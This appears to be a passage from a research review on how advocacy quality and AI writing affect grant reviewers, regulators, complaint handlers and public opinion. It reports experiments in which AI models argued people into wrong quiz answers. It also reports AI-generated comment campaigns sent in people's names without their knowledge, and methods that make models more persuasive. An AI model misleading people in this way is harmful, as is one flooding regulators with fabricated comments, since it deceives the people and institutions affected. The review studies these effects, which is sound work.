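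This doesn't show that reviewers are immune to good writing. A 3.7-point gap with that p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. If the panellists without the text had ranked applications at random, their agreement with the regular panel would have fallen by only about 9 points, from 59% to 50%. So the experiment could barely have detected total dependence on the text, and had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

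The underlying problem is that panellists agreed so little. The 58.9% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two Dutch panellists' overall scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. For the proposed research alone, the correlation is about 0.11. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) reports a similarly low average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers of 2,267 British applications.

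Good writing can help applicants a lot even when reviewers disagree this much. Suppose half of all applicants polish their proposals, and polishing adds 0.2 standard deviations to every reviewer's score. Agreement between reviewers would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. But if the funder supports 15% of applications, about 17% of the polished ones would succeed, compared with 13% of the others.

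Reliance on CVs may also have hidden an effect. Panellists agreed more about the applicants than about their plans, so most of the agreement on overall scores probably came from the CVs, which everybody had. Simsek and colleagues suggest that people with strong CVs may write stronger proposals, which would make the text partly redundant. They also suggest that reviewers rely on status when quality is hard to judge, and note that CVs may matter more in competitions for individual awards, like this one, than in those for collaborative projects. The experiment covered only the first round, before outside experts read the proposals.

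### Promotional language

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied far more proposals but could not control who wrote which. They counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They did the same for 3,210 applications from one US university to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US public funder of other basic science.

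The typical proposal contained about one promotional word in every hundred. At the foundation, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding (0.38 in log-odds), which would raise a typical proposal's chance from 15% to about 20%. The chance rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most promotional. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker for the US applications. These estimates adjust for the applicant's past publications, citations and grants, and for the proposal's length and readability, among other things. Readability had little or no relationship with funding.

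However, researchers with better projects may have more to boast about. Proposals with more promotional words also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, which is how Peng and colleagues measured innovativeness. Among funded proposals, the more promotional ones led to papers in journals with higher citation rates. Innovativeness can't explain the funding result by itself, because the foundation was no more likely to fund proposals that scored highly on this measure. But reviewers can see many other strengths that a list of references doesn't reveal.

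Some of the 139 words are also ordinary descriptions. The list includes "international", "interdisciplinary", "experienced" and "reproducible", and a proposal from an experienced international team could use all four accurately. A reviewer who preferred that proposal might be responding to the team rather than to the wording.

Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and used a language model, SciBERT, to score how positive the text sounded. When they replaced all the promotional words, the score fell for about nine in ten of the US proposals. This result adds little evidence about reviewers, since no person judged the altered proposals, and one would expect promotional words to sound more positive than neutral ones. Some replacements also changed the claim, as when a "revolutionary innovation" became a "different innovation".

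A positive tone predicted funding by itself, but not once the analysis also included the share of promotional words, so tone may not be what matters. To find out whether promotional words themselves sway reviewers, a funder would have to send the original proposal to some reviewers and a toned-down version to others.

### Editing the same paper

Feld and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with economics papers and found that professional editing raised the average chance of conference acceptance by 8.4 percentage points. Writing experts judged the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written, and economists judged them 0.20 standard deviations better overall. So about a third of the improvement in the writing carried over to opinions of the research. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which having once been a colleague of the editor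 raised an author's chance of getting a paper past the first screening by 3.7 points.

The gain was 11.1 points for papers that were originally poorly written and 5.8 points for the rest. The 5.8-point gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups, but it would make sense for editing to help poorly written papers more.

An older experiment found the opposite. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the versions that were easier to read. Feld and colleagues used more papers and a better design, so their result deserves more weight. Attitudes may also have changed, because campaigns for plain language have become much more prominent since 1980.

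The effect on grants could be smaller or larger than the effect on papers. It could be smaller because grant reviewers often have a CV to rely on, and many will spend longer on each application than the few minutes the economists spent on each paper. Also, only four of the 22 students who wrote the papers were native English speakers, and an experienced applicant's prose probably needs less work. The effect could be larger because a proposal consists largely of promises rather than results that a reader can examine, which leaves more room for presentation to matter.

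### Applications written with AI

Any applicant can now get similar editing from a language model in minutes. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After the release of ChatGPT, these terms became 52% more common at the NSF, 27% more common at the NIH and 54% more common at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in Britain. Abstract and sentence lengths barely changed. AI-style language has spread, but these figures can't show whether it helps applicants, because they leave out failed applications.

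In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) also studied rejected applications. Two large US universities gave them the abstracts of all their applications from 2021 to 2025, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the NSF. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, then compared applications by the same researcher. An increase in AI involvement from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of NIH funding. If the starting chance is 20%, that is an increase of about 0.23 in log-odds. They found no clear relationship at the NSF, though the smaller number of applications also made one harder to detect.

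The NIH result may reflect what applicants proposed rather than how well they wrote. Applications with more AI involvement were also closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, their similarity to funded work hardly changed, so the effect seems to go beyond wording. AI may help applicants propose what reviewers already like, or researchers may use AI more for their routine applications, which would have done well anyway. Comparing each researcher's applications with one another doesn't rule out the second explanation, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the success.

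There is no sign that the NIH ended up with worse projects. Grants with more AI involvement produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. Early paper counts are a crude measure of quality, and they would not show whether reviewers had passed over more original ideas.

### Is polished writing still a sign of quality?

The theory of costly signalling implies that polish loses its value as evidence once weak applicants can produce it as easily as strong ones. The best data on this come from research papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. For those posted since 2023, they checked which had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

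Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language. They also found it when they compared the complexity of the writing with reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

If polished prose is easy to produce, it should tell reviewers little about quality, but that doesn't obviously explain why complex writing would become a bad sign. Authors with little to report may leave more of the writing to the model, so that very elaborate prose indicates heavy use of AI. The study didn't test this explanation.

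The study is limited as evidence about advocacy in two ways. It measured complexity mainly by the length of sentences and words, so its findings concern prose that sounds learned. Feld and colleagues' editors aimed for nearly the opposite, and clear writing may have kept more of its value. The study also measured quality only by reviewers' and editors' decisions. Those decisions show that elaborate AI prose generally wasn't enough to get weak papers accepted, but some may still have done better than they deserved.

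The same reversal may not have happened in grant review. In Qian and colleagues' data, applications with more AI involvement also had more complex writing, and at the NIH they were more successful. Reviewers may find it harder to discount impressive prose when there are no results to compare it with. Two studies that measure different things are not enough to establish this, and the data on papers end in mid-2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now.

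Later data will be harder to interpret. Naser found that the telltale words have become less common at the NSF and UKRI since a peak in 2024–2025, while their use at the NIH has kept rising. The declines may mean that applicants are using AI less, that newer models use these words less often, or that applicants are deleting words they know look suspicious. If AI text no longer stands out, researchers can't compare AI-assisted applications with the rest unless applicants disclose their AI use.

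### How funders have responded

Funders also have far more to read. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). That is 60% more than the 4,807 it received a year earlier. The council plans to fund 373 of the new applications, or under 5%, compared with 8.8% in the previous round.

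AI is probably only part of the cause. The ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their PhD, instead of seven. But applications had already grown by 13% and then 22% in the two previous rounds (The Brussels Times, *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, 2026). Applications for Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by 37% in two years, but by only 3.9% in the second year (ERC, 2026). If applications grow faster than panels, reviewers will have less time for each proposal and may rely more on its prose.

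**Limits on applications.** Under the new rules, each applicant may normally submit only one proposal (*The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*). The 60% rise happened under the same programme. A limit per person prevents anyone from submitting a dozen AI-written proposals, but it can't reduce the number of people who apply and doesn't affect how persuasive each proposal is.

Qian and colleagues report that in July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. The NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. A ban is difficult to enforce without a reliable way to detect AI text, and Naser warns against treating word counts as a stable way to detect it.

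AI rejected half of the applications to a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the organisation responsible, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to its later article, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

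Yusuf's results give some idea of the errors such screening could make. The best of six small, freely available models had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual human reviewer. A funder that used such a model to discard half of its applications would lose about 44% of those that a given reviewer would have placed in the top half. Using a second human reviewer instead would lose about 42%. Members of the final panels agreed much more with each other (a correlation of 0.38) than with the model (0.14). More capable models might do better, but measuring accuracy by agreement with human reviewers can't show whether good writing affects a model's scores any less than a person's.

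Simsek and colleagues suggest that funders could make their first selection from CVs and short summaries instead of full proposals. This could save a great deal of work. In a survey they cite, academics at top US universities spent about 8% of their working time on grant proposals. It would also remove most of the text that AI can polish. The obvious objection is that it favours people who are already successful. Simsek and colleagues reply that this advantage would not grow much, because reviewers seem to make similar choices with or without the proposals. That finding has a margin of error of 9 points, so a funder should run a larger trial before relying on it.

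Funders can also make reviewers break their judgement into parts. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) registered a field experiment with 532 planned reviews, four for each of 133 proposals. Three reviewers use the standard form. The fourth must first list the project's possible outcomes, rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimate its probability. The score is the sum of each value times its probability, so a project with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 60% chance of one worth 4 would score 2.7 + 2.4 = 5.1. The reviewer then fills in the standard form and cannot go back and change the estimates.

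The experiment is meant to test whether reviewers avoid risky projects, but the new form might also make it harder for a good general impression to raise every score. The registration contains no results yet. The last reviewer to join each proposal always gets the new form, so the experiment can't separate the form's effect from any difference between people who respond late and those who respond early.

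Simsek and colleagues mention that some funders are trying lotteries, but give no results. In one version, reviewers pick out the good proposals and the funder draws winners from them at random. Suppose a funder can support 10% of applications, and that polish again adds 0.2 standard deviations to an applicant's score. If the highest scores win, polish raises an average applicant's chance from 10% to about 14%. If the top 30% enter a draw in which one in three wins, polish raises it only to about 12.4%. The lottery therefore removes about 40% of the benefit of polish, but it also removes the same share of the benefit of having a better project, because every proposal in the draw has the same chance of winning.

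## Regulators, public comments and hearings

Regulators hear from many sides, while grant reviewers usually hear only from the applicant. But some of those sides have far more money, data and access to officials than others. The side that argues best usually has these advantages too, so the effect of advocacy quality is harder to measure in regulation than in courts or grant review.

Regulators hear arguments in three main settings:

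| Setting | Who supplies most of the information | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public comments on a draft rule | Regulated companies and their associations | Agency staff, and courts if someone sues |
| Contested hearings on prices | The company that wants to charge more | The regulator's staff and opposing parties |
| Expert committees on new drugs | The company that makes the drug | The regulator's scientists and the committee |

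### Comments on draft rules

To make most binding rules, a US federal agency must publish a proposal, invite and consider public comments, and explain the final rule's basis and purpose (*Administrative Conference & Empirical Research*, 2015). In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

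One explanation is that hardly anyone except regulated firms sends comments an agency can use. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general ones.

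Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, came closer to measuring the quality of the arguments. They collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, and matched 52,672 of them to organisations whose wealth they could look up. They measured a comment's sophistication by counting its financial terms and legal citations. They measured its success by counting the words in phrases, each at least ten words long, that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft rule.

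Wealthier organisations sent more technical comments, and more of their text appeared in the final rules. The technical and legal content of the comments accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and lobbying budgets accounted for little. Organisations with more members did no better than others.

This suggests that expertise matters more than political spending, but the measures are rough. A long comment tends to contain more technical terms and matching phrases than a short one, even if it argues no better. The agency also discusses the comments in the final rule's preamble, so an organisation can score highly because the agency quoted its argument before rejecting it.

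Carpenter and colleagues checked the highest-scoring comments and found that they had often led to real changes. For example, the campaign group Occupy the SEC asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to extend a rule on banks' investments to their top employees' investments, and the SEC did. The highest-scoring comment was one a law firm prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce and others. It included a marked-up copy of the draft rule, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. But these top-scoring comments don't show what a typical score means.

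Earlier studies had mixed results on whether resources help organisations influence regulators. Carpenter and colleagues cite one in which the SEC was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying, and another in which an organisation's resources had no apparent relationship with whether it won changes. Both results could be right, since an agency can name an organisation without making the changes it wants.

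### Access to officials

Firms seem to have most of their advantage before anyone sends a comment. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, used a language model to extract about 395,000 positions from more than 65,000 letters on 417 proposed SEC rules. They then checked how often each group agreed with the SEC, compared with the average letter writer:

| Group | Agreement with the draft | With the outcome, when the SEC adopted the provision | With the outcome, when the SEC dropped it |
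| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | +7.9 points | +1.2 points | −8.8 points |
| Small private investors | −7.1 points | Slightly lower | About +7 points |

Because a letter can't influence a draft that the SEC has already published, the firms' early advantage must come from something else, such as private meetings or officials who already share their view. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the draft. Meetings accompanied 15% of the firms' responses and 1% of the small investors'.

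Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used stock prices to compare lobbying through meetings with lobbying through written comments. Both were associated with unusual gains in firms' share prices in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, but the gains associated with meetings were larger. Firms can also argue their case in meetings, so this doesn't show that access matters more than argument, but it does show that a study of written comments can miss much of the advocacy. For example, according to Carpenter and colleagues, Federal Reserve officials writing the rule on debit card fees had several individual meetings with large banks and none with a small one.

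Very little of this research tests whether the influential comments were right. *Comments that Count* (2026) gives a hint from SEC rules on how companies are run. Public companies mostly sent letters that favoured their managers, and the SEC was more likely to cite these companies' letters and make material changes in response. When the SEC cited a company over a change that favoured managers, the company's shares fell by an unusual amount after the final rule came out. Investors apparently thought these successful arguments had made the rules worse for shareholders, whom the SEC is supposed to protect.

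None of these studies isolates the effect of advocacy quality. No published experiment seems to have given rule-writers the same points and data in well-argued and badly argued comments while also varying the apparent sender. There is good evidence that well-resourced organisations do better, and reasonable evidence that their expertise is part of the reason, but how much of their advantage comes from the quality of their arguments is unknown.

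### Price hearings with and without an opponent

Most US electricity companies have had local monopolies, so state commissions decide what they may charge. A central question is the return on equity, the profit a company may earn on its shareholders' investment. The company files its costs and proposes a return, and then the commission's staff and other parties present their own evidence at public hearings. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, from the National Council on Electricity Policy, explains that individual customers can't realistically take part in proceedings this complex. Many states therefore fund a consumer advocate, an office that can see the company's evidence, call expert witnesses and appeal to the courts.

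Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied all 1,349 major reviews of electricity prices from 1980 to 2007. They compared states with and without a consumer advocate, and states before and after they created one. Commissions allowed an average return of 13.5%, and the return was about 0.45 percentage points lower with an advocate. For an average company in 2007, that difference meant $7.9 million less income a year, or about $6 off a household's annual bill. The average advocate's office had a yearly budget of only $1–2 million.

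Companies in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in any given year, probably because they put off asking for increases they might not get. The requests they still made may have been unusually strong, so Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in returns was 0.33 points.

The result is plausible, but the design has weaknesses. The analysis adjusts for interest rates but not for each calendar year, so part of the effect it attributes to advocates could be a nationwide fall in allowed returns. States may also have created advocates when their politics were turning against the electricity companies. To address this, Fremeth and colleagues used whether a state had an ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, to predict whether it had an advocate. This raised the estimate to 0.83 points. But they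 expect ombudsmen to be more common in states that favour consumers, which might also choose tougher commissioners.

The comparison is between having an advocate and having none, as it was for asylum seekers with and without a lawyer. An advocate brings new calculations, expert witnesses and the threat of an appeal, as well as better arguments. A lower return is also not necessarily a better decision, because a company that earns too little may not invest enough. Advocates also shifted costs between customers. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that advocates saved households about $42 a year by making businesses pay a larger share, but this figure depends on just three states that created advocates after 1990.

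### Expert committees on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice on a new drug. The drug's maker presents its trials, FDA scientists present their own analysis, and members of the public, often patients, can speak. The experts then vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its committee had voted that the evidence wasn't enough to show the drug worked.

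These committees look like a good place to study advocacy because the members are experts, their votes are public, and the FDA holds the full trial data. Researchers can record who speaks, whether speakers or members have financial ties to the company, and how each member votes. But strong cases may attract better advocacy here too, since patients have more reason to speak for a drug that has helped them.

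The members of a committee all hear the same presentations, as Supreme Court justices do. Comparing their votes can therefore reveal bias among members with ties to the company, but not the effect of advocacy. No one appears to have run an experiment that gave similar panels the same trial data with different presentations.

### Consumer complaints edited with AI

The best evidence that presentation matters in a regulatory process comes from complaints about banks and other financial firms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collects the complaints, but the firm named in each complaint decides whether to offer any relief.

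*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 of these complaints. The share that a detection program confidently labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. Firms gave relief for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those probably written by people.

People who use AI may have different complaints from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used two features of the writer's area that predict AI use: internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home. If these features affect relief only by changing who uses AI, they can be used to estimate its effect. By this method, AI use raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points. A version of the analysis on the log-odds scale gave 0.34, close to the 0.36 for professionally edited economics papers.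 Neither feature predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption that they affect relief only through AI use. But AI may also have led new kinds of people to complain, and the data can't rule that out.

Shin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which people imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Editing raised the ratings by 0.31 points among the general public and 0.32 among people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, where the original and edited complaints were equally long, editing raised the ratings by 0.17 points.

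For comparison, participants in a pilot study rated complaints 0.53 points higher if the firm had actually provided compensation. The effect of editing was therefore between a third and three-fifths as large. Editing looks powerful in this comparison partly because the participants' ratings only loosely matched the firms' real decisions.

The experiments show that better presentation alone makes people more willing to pay a complainant in a hypothetical case. It probably also increased the relief that real complainants received, though firms' employees must also consider money and company rules. Whether the extra relief was deserved is unknown. Shin and colleagues estimate that the people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, so some may have had good complaints that they couldn't express well.

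AI models that decide complaints may depend less on how people write. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite real CFPB complaints in 36 styles typical of people of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then chose remedies. On complaints held back for the final test, the average difference between groups in how often they received money never exceeded half a percentage point. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the facts than to changes in style.

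Those ratios partly reflect how drastic the changes were. One version added a documented error by the bank, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. The styles also imitated different kinds of people rather than good and bad advocates. Even so, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the imitated group, such as small differences in wording.

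### Public comments generated with AI

In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution in much of Southern California voted 7–5 against placing fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Board items usually attract fewer than six comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, doesn't fully support its headline.

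The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders to check whether they had written the messages. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. That is enough to show a problem, but five replies are too few to estimate how common it was among the 20,000 supposed senders. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so many of the messages may have had a real person's consent. It also isn't clear whether the AI wrote whole letters or only varied their wording.

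People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and the campaign's organiser says almost 40 local governments opposed them. Residents also objected to the cost at the meeting. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate.

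A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area over phasing out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the regulator at least 85 letters on behalf of a business group. The regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay after noting local opposition. The letters may have influenced that recommendation, but the staff may have had other reasons. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) describes apparently fake comments against renewable energy elsewhere in the US.

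These campaigns differ from the edited complaints because they mainly change how many people seem to care. Organised campaigns already produce most public comments on federal rules, according to *Public Pressure*, but officials can recognise thousands of identical letters and treat them as a petition. AI can make every letter different, so a personal letter, like a polished grant proposal, becomes weaker evidence of effort. This should matter most for boards that weigh public opinion, and less for technical rules, where one good argument can count for more than thousands of letters.

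### Safeguards

**Independent staff analysis.** An agency's own experts can test a claim even when no opponent turns up. In 2006 the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois regulators for an 11.0% return. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, a consumer group's expert witness argued for a substantially lower return than the company wanted, and the commission settled on 10.045%. About 85% of the cut was already in the staff's recommendation. This is only one case, and Fremeth and colleagues found no clear sign that commissions with more staff allowed lower returns, although staff numbers are a poor measure of how well staff check the evidence.

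At a price hearing, opponents can cross-examine the company's witnesses about their figures, whereas people who submit written comments face no such questioning. Cross-examination works only if an opponent can afford to prepare for it, and consumer advocates concentrate on the largest companies. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that an advocate lowers the return by 0.59 points for a company that supplies a whole state, and by about 0.39 for one with a tiny share of the market.

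**The duty to answer.** Courts can overturn a regulator's decision if the regulator ignored important evidence or gave no good reason for the decision. This protects a small organisation that makes a strong point, but it also favours whoever can afford to make the most points. The Regulatory Review's article argues that, for this reason, court enforcement of the duty biases rules towards regulated firms. AI could let poorer groups send detailed comments too, but it could also overwhelm the agency's staff with plausible points that need an answer.

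A regulator's answer to a comment also doesn't show what persuaded the regulator. Downing and colleagues found that the SEC cited academics, lawyers and other experts far more often than their influence on the final rules would predict. The SEC may cite their letters to justify decisions it made for other reasons.

**Limits on private contact.** Agencies generally restrict off-the-record lobbying after they publish a proposal. The firms' advantage at the SEC is largest in the draft, so publishing records of meetings held before the proposal might do more to expose it.

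**Reducing the advantage of good writing.** Shin and colleagues suggest building AI writing help for everyone into the CFPB's complaint form. Priest instead tested having one model rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before another model decides. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gaps linked to education and social class by 94% and 87%, with almost no loss of sensitivity to the facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it didn't make decisions on individual complaints more consistent. Rewriting also can't supply missing evidence, which is why Carpenter and colleagues suggest paying for legal and technical help for poorer organisations.

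## How persuasive AI models are as advocates

In the experiments with edited papers and complaints, an editor or a model improved arguments that people had already made. A model can also do an advocate's whole job of choosing the arguments, finding the facts and answering objections. Researchers have tested this mainly by having models chat with members of the public about quiz questions or politics.

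### Models against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

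| Who argued | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Change in log-odds | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70.2% | – | 70.2% | – |
| A paid person | 78.0% | +0.41 | 62.4% | −0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | +0.69 | 55.1% | −0.65 |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, by about the same margin when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who faced a human persuader got 70.2% right, the same as people who took the quiz alone. People who faced Claude got just under 69% right.

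A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, but it was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each question. The fall was steepest when Claude argued for wrong answers. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they afterwards chose Claude's answer 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. Someone who reviews many proposals from one model may similarly learn to discount its arguments, but only if they can recognise the bad ones.

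The human persuaders were ordinary online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Skilled persuaders might have done much better.

### Models against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against much stronger opponents: 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most conversations were about one of ten UK policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again.

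| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat | Models' lead over this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. The difference is 0.6 to 1.1 in log-odds. The comparable figure for a better-graded oral argument at the US Supreme Court is about 0.55, but the participants had much less reason than a justice to keep their first view.

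The models also persuaded people to donate small sums. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

Most of the models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a second round, 43 of the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which may be chance, and the models still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the lead disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

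So at equal length and speed, these models argued about as well as the best human debaters. That matters where a court or funder limits the length of a submission and a human advocate has weeks to write it. It is less reassuring about human approval of AI proposals, where the model is often the only advocate and nobody limits how much it writes.

The effects faded with time. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The charity appeals had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading would do little to protect an adjudicator who decides straight after reading the argument.

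### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier and larger study tested how to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size | 3.5 points |
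| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, leading companies' models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model used its predictions to pick one. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. An organisation can therefore build a persuasive AI without using a huge model.

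Most of the successful changes also made the models state more facts. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse. For example, telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Telling models to use facts doesn't make all of them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same fact-based instructions with US participants. In their first experiment, the instructions made little difference to three of the models and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Its effect on the share of people taking its side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The number of claims a model makes is also only a rough guide to what persuades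 people. More claims may help because a listener is more likely to hear the one argument that matters to them, or because the case looks stronger.

### A ceiling or further growth?

Older models were not clearly more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference, with a slight upward trend over the years that may reflect changes in how researchers used the models. Chen and colleagues give a cleaner comparison over time. In similar earlier work, Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The 2025 models were more persuasive, raising support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. A conversation lasts longer than a one-minute video advertisement, but the older model also had that advantage.

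There are good reasons to expect persuasiveness to grow more slowly from here. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so a gain of 8 points from size alone would take 100,000 times as much computing power. Size made no clear difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. The newer models in the 2026 study moved opinions by about 13 points. The comparison is loose because the studies used different issues and control groups, but it shows no large gain.

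People can also absorb only a limited amount of information. In the 2026 study, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim added less than the one before. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to 37 was associated with a gain of roughly 4 points. If that pattern continued, gaining another 4 points would take more than 110 claims per conversation. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which would take about half of a 14-minute conversation to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute.

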